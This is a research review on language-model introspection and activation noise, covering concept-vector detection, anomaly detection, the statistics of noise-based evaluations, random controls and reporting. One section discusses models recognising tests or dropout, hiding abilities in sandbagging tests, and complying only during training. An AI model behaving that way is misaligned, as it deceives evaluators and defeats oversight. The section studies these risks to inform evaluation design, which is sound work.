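The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the weights were random. Attention carries some trace of the altered sentence to later tokens whatever the weights are. In a separate test on untrained networks, a probe still found the sentence 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of text, compared with 10.9% without a perturbation.

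Rubin and colleagues argue that a model can therefore locate a perturbation without a general ability to inspect its own computation. The signal is easy to detect, and the model later learns to use it in an answer. However, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same signal. The comparison also depends on the layer where the vector is injected. The released model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the injection was in layer 6 instead of layer 0.

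### Injected concepts

Most research on whether models notice changes to their activations uses concept vectors. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Without an injection, the released models made no false reports in 100 trials. Unlike the small Llama model, Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often when the vectors were injected.

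Random vectors were harder for Opus 4.1 to detect. It noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the strength used in the main tests. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no response to Gaussian noise in a Qwen model that could detect concept vectors of the same length.

Zou, Sun and colleagues report the sharpest contrast in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They listed ten tokens, added a vector to at most one of them, and asked the model to name that token's position or answer "none". The table shows how often each model named the right position when the labels were digits in order.

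| Model | Concept vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0% |

This comparison favours concept vectors, because the researchers tuned the layer and strength for them and kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Allowing models to answer "none" also hides some of their sensitivity to random vectors. When Qwen and Llama did name a position for a random vector, they were correct about a quarter of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

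Still, these results are very different from the near-perfect scores for noise. They also differ from those of Rubin and colleagues, who used random vectors in half their trials. The released model averaged 89.6%, so it must have located at least 79% of the random vectors. The most likely reason for these differences is the amount of text affected. Zou and colleagues changed one token at one layer, Rubin and colleagues changed a whole sentence, and Fornasiere and colleagues changed a whole sentence in every layer. Evaluators who add noise to every token in many layers are closer to the last case.

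The wording of the question also has a large effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept during an earlier turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. The probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered "yes" rose from 0.3% with a plain question to 39.9% after the model read a document arguing that models can introspect, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate. In all three models they tested, the middle layers carried a stronger signal than the final answer.

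Refusal training may be part of the reason. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised its detection of concept vectors from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In the same paper, Olmo learned to tell injections from clean runs only during DPO, but it could locate noise before any such training. The type of question may explain this difference better than the type of perturbation, because the base model also answered at chance when Fornasiere and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about noise.

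### Whether this is introspection

Lindsey calls a report introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the internal state it describes, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and comes from an internal representation of that state. He says his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simpler ability could explain the results. A model might detect that something is unusual without representing it as a change to its own activations. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had broadly reproduced Lindsey's results, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish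 manipulated prompts from injections.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that models detect a disturbance better than they identify it. When Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought but named the wrong one, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They still count detection as a form of introspection, and compare the models to people who notice something odd in their own thinking and then invent an explanation.

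Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be the first step of introspection, so it isn't a rival explanation. They traced the reports to a group of attention heads in the middle layers, which influences whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two later heads, which help select the position. Resetting the first group to its values from a clean run suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the position. This shows that the model doesn't translate the disturbance directly into a label, but not that it represents the disturbance as a fact about itself, which Singh and colleagues would require.

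A general sense that something is unusual could explain how models locate and report noise. It less easily explains how the Qwen models tell dropout from noise, since both are unusual, but that result is the weakest of the four, with only two models showing it without examples. For testing, it matters little what this ability is called, because even crude anomaly detection could change how a model behaves.

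### Noise as a cue to training or testing

Some models can already recognize a test from its text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that linear probes could detect this recognition in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The usual worry is that a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Evaluators can try to make their prompts more realistic, but noise in the activations would be a cue that doesn't depend on the prompt.

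Dropout could reveal training in the same way, because developers who use it switch it off before release. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model has a reason to act differently during training than after release. If it gives an unwanted answer during training, its trainers will change the model, but after release it can give the answer it prefers. A model that recognized dropout could use it to tell when to comply. Many recent models are trained without dropout, which limits the risk, but some still use it. Nobody has tested whether models trained with dropout or noise recognize it better.

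In a sandbagging test, a reaction to the noise could distort the score in either direction. If the model took the noise as a sign that it was being tested, it might hide its ability more carefully, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had no hidden ability. It might instead start to cooperate if it took the noise as a sign of training, and its score would rise even though the noise hadn't disrupted anything.

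These are possibilities, and no experiment described here shows a model changing its behaviour because it noticed noise. The models answered direct questions about perturbations, and in some prompts the researchers had written a line for the model saying that it was carefully introspecting. Lindsey came closer to an unprompted test by asking Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Concept injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. The large Llama model reacted without being asked when it returned to the question while a steering vector pushed it off topic, but it could have noticed the problem by reading its own text.

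The noise experiments also made detection easier than it might be in practice. They perturbed one sentence in an otherwise clean prompt, so the model had normal activations to compare it with. An evaluator would more often add noise to the whole prompt, the whole answer or the weights, which leaves no clean text for comparison. It is unknown whether models can recognize noise present from the first token.

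## Designing evaluations that use noise

A model's score can change by several points between two runs with identical settings and no added noise. To show that activation noise has an effect, an experimenter has to measure this variation too. The experiment also needs enough questions and noise draws that repeating it with new ones would probably give a similar result.

### How much identical runs differ

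*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same coding agent, a model that uses software tools to fix bugs. It tested 12 combinations of model, temperature and tool set-up, running each ten times on the same 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 17.

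Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation for any of the agents. The main cause is probably rounding, which depends on how many requests a server processes together. According to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, this number changes with the load on the server, so the same request can get different answers at different times of day. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, which MLPs process a token can also depend on what other people's requests contain.

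Running the model on a private machine doesn't solve this if the machine changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always output the most likely word. The table shows the standard deviation of their AIME24 scores, in percentage points, for three number formats.

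| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write much longer answers. Nine points on AIME24 corresponds to fewer than three of its 30 problems. On the much larger MATH-500, the standard deviations in BF16 were 0.8 to 1.6 points.

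Rounding probably mattered much less when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs on each of six set-ups, and in BF16 the averages varied across set-ups with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points. They attribute most of this variation to rounding, but sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points if each answer varied around its problem's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The averages in FP32 also varied by up to 1.2 points.

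It isn't clear which batch size gives the least variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with batches of 8 than with batches of 32. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each setting 50 times in *Beyond Reproducibility* and found that the variation grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16. An experimenter should therefore use the same batch size with and without noise. Fu and colleagues also found that rounding noticeably affected only tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Counting the tokens in that range in a single run may therefore show how sensitive a model is to rounding.

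An AI judge can add variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent configuration on 95 tasks, with a judge that writes new marking criteria each time. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Even if the agent had an independent 69% chance of passing each task in every run, the standard deviation would be only 4.7 points. Something may have raised or lowered scores across whole runs, although 23 runs are too few to rule out chance.

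Caching can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the repeated answers in one experiment were identical byte for byte, because a server between the researcher and the models was returning saved copies. A similar problem could affect experiments with activation noise, because many systems save the keys and values for a prompt and reuse them when the same prompt is sent again. If the noise is added to the prompt's activations, a run meant to draw new noise could silently reuse the old draw, or a run meant to have no noise could reuse noisy values.

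### The variance of an average score

Suppose an experimenter applies each of R noise draws to the same N questions. The variance of the average score is

variance = (question variance)/N + (draw variance)/R + (residual variance)/(NR)

The question variance exists because some questions are harder than others. The draw variance exists because some draws raise or lower the score on all questions. The residual covers everything else, such as sampling luck and draws that help on one question but not another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer version of this formula for prompts with different wordings. Here, a noise draw takes the place of a wording.

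For example, take 200 questions and five draws:

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.4 | 0.16 | 200 | 0.00080 |
| Draws | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 5 | 0.00018 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1,000 | 0.00009 |
| Total | | | | 0.00107 |

The standard error is the square root of the total, or about 3.3 percentage points. The residual is realistic for the coding agents above, because a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs of 500 tasks implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.34 if the tasks vary independently.

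Adding questions doesn't reduce the draw term. With 20,000 questions and the same five draws, the standard error would still be 1.4 points. Draws can vary far more than in this example. Niyigaba and colleagues found a standard deviation of 30 points across five trials of weight noise, so the average of those trials has a standard error of about 13 points, however many questions each trial used.

Treating the 1,000 answers in the example as independent is a mistake. At 50% accuracy, it would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the true value. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of the same mistake on 99 programming problems with five runs each. The resulting interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for predicting scores on new problems. For the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have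 been, because it counted differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, where a model at temperature zero gives the same answer every time. Ten runs on 30 questions would then look like 300 observations but contain no more information than 30.

Messing shows that when confidence intervals leave out error shared across questions, they become less reliable as the number of questions grows, because the interval shrinks while the shared error stays the same. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), for example, one way of comparing models with probes had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited questions would raise that only to 0.021, but unlimited prompt wordings would raise it to 0.541.

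A judge is another shared source of error. On four sets of open-ended questions, Anand estimates that a single AI judge scoring from 0 to 5 could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median improvement claimed in published papers was 0.28. Asking the judge to choose between two answers was more reliable, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. An evaluation that uses a judge to compare clean and noisy stories should therefore present each pair in both orders.

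The draw term exists because every question uses the same draws. If every question gets its own draws, the draw variance is also divided by NR and becomes negligible. This makes the average more precise, but the experimenter can no longer see whether a few draws produced most of the effect. An auditor looking for one good draw should share draws across questions, while someone measuring the average effect usually shouldn't.

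### Pairing each question with its own clean run

The 3.3 points is the uncertainty in one score. To measure the effect of noise, the experimenter should subtract each question's clean score from its noisy score and average the differences. If the clean model is deterministic and noise affects all questions alike, the question term cancels:

0.00018 + 0.00009 = 0.00027

The standard error is then about 1.6 points.

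With right-or-wrong scores, noise can't affect all questions alike, because it can only lower the score on a question that the clean model gets right. Suppose the clean model gets half the questions right and noise reverses each result 10% of the time. These figures give exactly the question and residual standard deviations in the example. The average effect is −10 points on the questions the clean model got right and +10 on the others, so the effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. This adds 0.1²/200 = 0.00005 to the variance and raises the standard error to 1.8 points. The extra term matters only for conclusions about other questions, since the effect on these 200 doesn't depend on which questions the experimenter might have chosen.

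A clean model that isn't deterministic also needs repeated runs. If its answers have the same residual standard deviation of 0.3, a single clean run adds 0.09/200 = 0.00045 to the variance, which raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.7 points. Five clean runs reduce it to 1.9 points. Comparing many noisy runs with a single clean run is therefore a poor use of computing time.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports the standard error of the difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per model and no pairing, the standard error is 6 points. Pairing alone or averaging many runs alone reduces it to 4 points, and doing both reduces it to 1 or 2.

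Repeats help less when measuring one model's score than in a paired comparison. When Zhou and colleagues measured single models' scores, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. About 80% of their problems were passed every time or failed every time, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems, which repeats can't reduce. Pairing removes most of that uncertainty, so what remains is mostly the kind that repeats reduce.

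Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to get a steady baseline, unless the experimenter wants to study the model at temperature zero. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, which triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Pairing can cancel that increase, but the average score may also change. One of the coding agents solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero.

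Batch-invariant kernels also make runs repeatable. These are low-level routines whose results don't depend on batch size, so they give identical outputs as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. FP32 is nearly repeatable across machines but takes twice the memory of BF16. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. If the model samples its words, using the same sampling seed for the clean and noisy runs keeps their answers the same until the noise changes a choice.

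With a deterministic baseline, the experimenter doesn't need to estimate each variance separately. They can compute the average difference from the baseline for each of the R draws, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √R to get the standard error. In the example, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so five draws give a standard error of 1.6 points. Because a standard deviation estimated from only five numbers is uncertain, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, or ±4.6 points instead of ±3.2. The experimenter would need about 14 draws to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points.

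If there is time for four times as many runs, it is better to add draws than questions. Twenty draws on 200 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, while five draws on 800 questions would reduce it only to 1.4.

### Choosing a fair random control

Comparing a perturbed run with a repeated clean run shows whether the perturbation has any effect. To show that its direction matters, an experimenter has to compare it with random perturbations, and the result can depend on which random perturbations are used.

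Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that break activations down into features and then rebuild the activations from those features, but the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original. In 2024, a researcher replaced a model's activations with rebuilt ones and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved. They moved about 2 to 4.5 times as far as when the researcher shifted the activations the same distance in a random direction. SAEs seemed to be losing information that was especially important to the model's predictions, and researchers called the errors "pathological".

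Ordinary random noise is an unusually gentle comparison, however, because it spreads evenly over every direction, while activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model's activations vary ten times as much along 40 directions as along the other 4,056. Only 1% of the squared length of ordinary noise lies along those 40 directions, but the share would be 50% if the noise varied the way the activations do. A model probably uses the directions in which its activations vary, so noise that matches this variation should do more damage than ordinary noise of the same length.

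Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore used random directions matched to the statistics of real activations. To make one:

1. Collect many activations from the chosen layer and compute their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.
2. Find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ.
3. Draw two vectors z₁ and z₂ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and compute L(z₁ − z₂).
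4. Scale the result to the same length as the perturbation it is meant to match.

The first step needs far more activations than dimensions, because n activations can vary in at most n − 1 directions. Giglemiani and colleagues used 32,000 activations for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

With this control, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6, in the middle of GPT-2 small, they changed the output about as much as matched random directions did. The result varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim couldn't explain why.

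They also found a flaw in an earlier control by Heimersheim and Mendel, which pushed each activation towards a random target. This partly subtracts the original activation, which does a lot of damage by itself. Without the subtraction, directions taken from real activations had barely more effect than matched random ones, so most of the earlier evidence that real directions are special no longer held.

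A covariance-matched random vector still differs from an SAE error. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, whereas a matched random direction doesn't depend on the activation. The matched control shows that SAE errors aren't unusually harmful for their size, but it doesn't show that they are random.

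The same concern applies to steering. The shuffled control for EAST, the method that made Mixtral less certain, is probably close to ordinary random noise, because shuffling destroys the relationships between the vector's entries. A matched random direction would be a stricter test of whether the EAST vector has a special effect on uncertainty.

### When noise is the measuring tool

Researchers also use noise to find where a model stores or processes information. In causal tracing, they might give a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer predicts "Paris". They then restore the clean activations one at a time. If the model predicts "Paris" again after they restore an activation, that activation probably carries the information needed for the prediction.

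Causal tracing works only if the noise stops the model from giving the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that the result is highly sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model could still give the right answer, so there was no lost answer to restore. Anyone using causal tracing should therefore repeat it at several noise levels and check that the same activations stand out.

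The choice of token also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that directly raise the score of the right name. With noise on the second "John", activation patching missed at least two of them. When the researchers instead corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", most versions of the method found all three.

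Later work has mostly replaced the noise with a different prompt, such as one about the Colosseum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* generally recommends this. Using a different prompt also makes the comparison clearer, because the experimenter knows what information changed, whereas noise removes an unknown amount of everything the embedding represents.

### What to report

Basic details are often missing from published evaluations. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. A report on activation noise should include:

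1. **Noise settings.** Give the site, the relative amplitude (per injection and in total) and the renewal. State whether different questions shared a draw, because the standard error depends on it. Show results at several amplitudes, and include the full prompts, since a model that notices the noise may treat it as a sign of a test.
2. **Seeds and machines.** Record separate seeds for noise and sampling, along with the number format, batch size, software version, and type and number of GPUs.
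3. **All draws.** Publish the score for every draw, not just the best one, with the mean and standard deviation.
4. **Failures.** Count empty, broken and unreadable answers as wrong, and report how many there were. If noise ruins 20 of 100 answers and 48 of the other 80 are right, the accuracy is 48%, but leaving out the failures would make it 60%.
5. **A held-out set.** Choose the amplitude, layers and any stopping rule on one set of questions, then test that single choice on different questions with new draws. Give the size of both sets and the number of settings tried.
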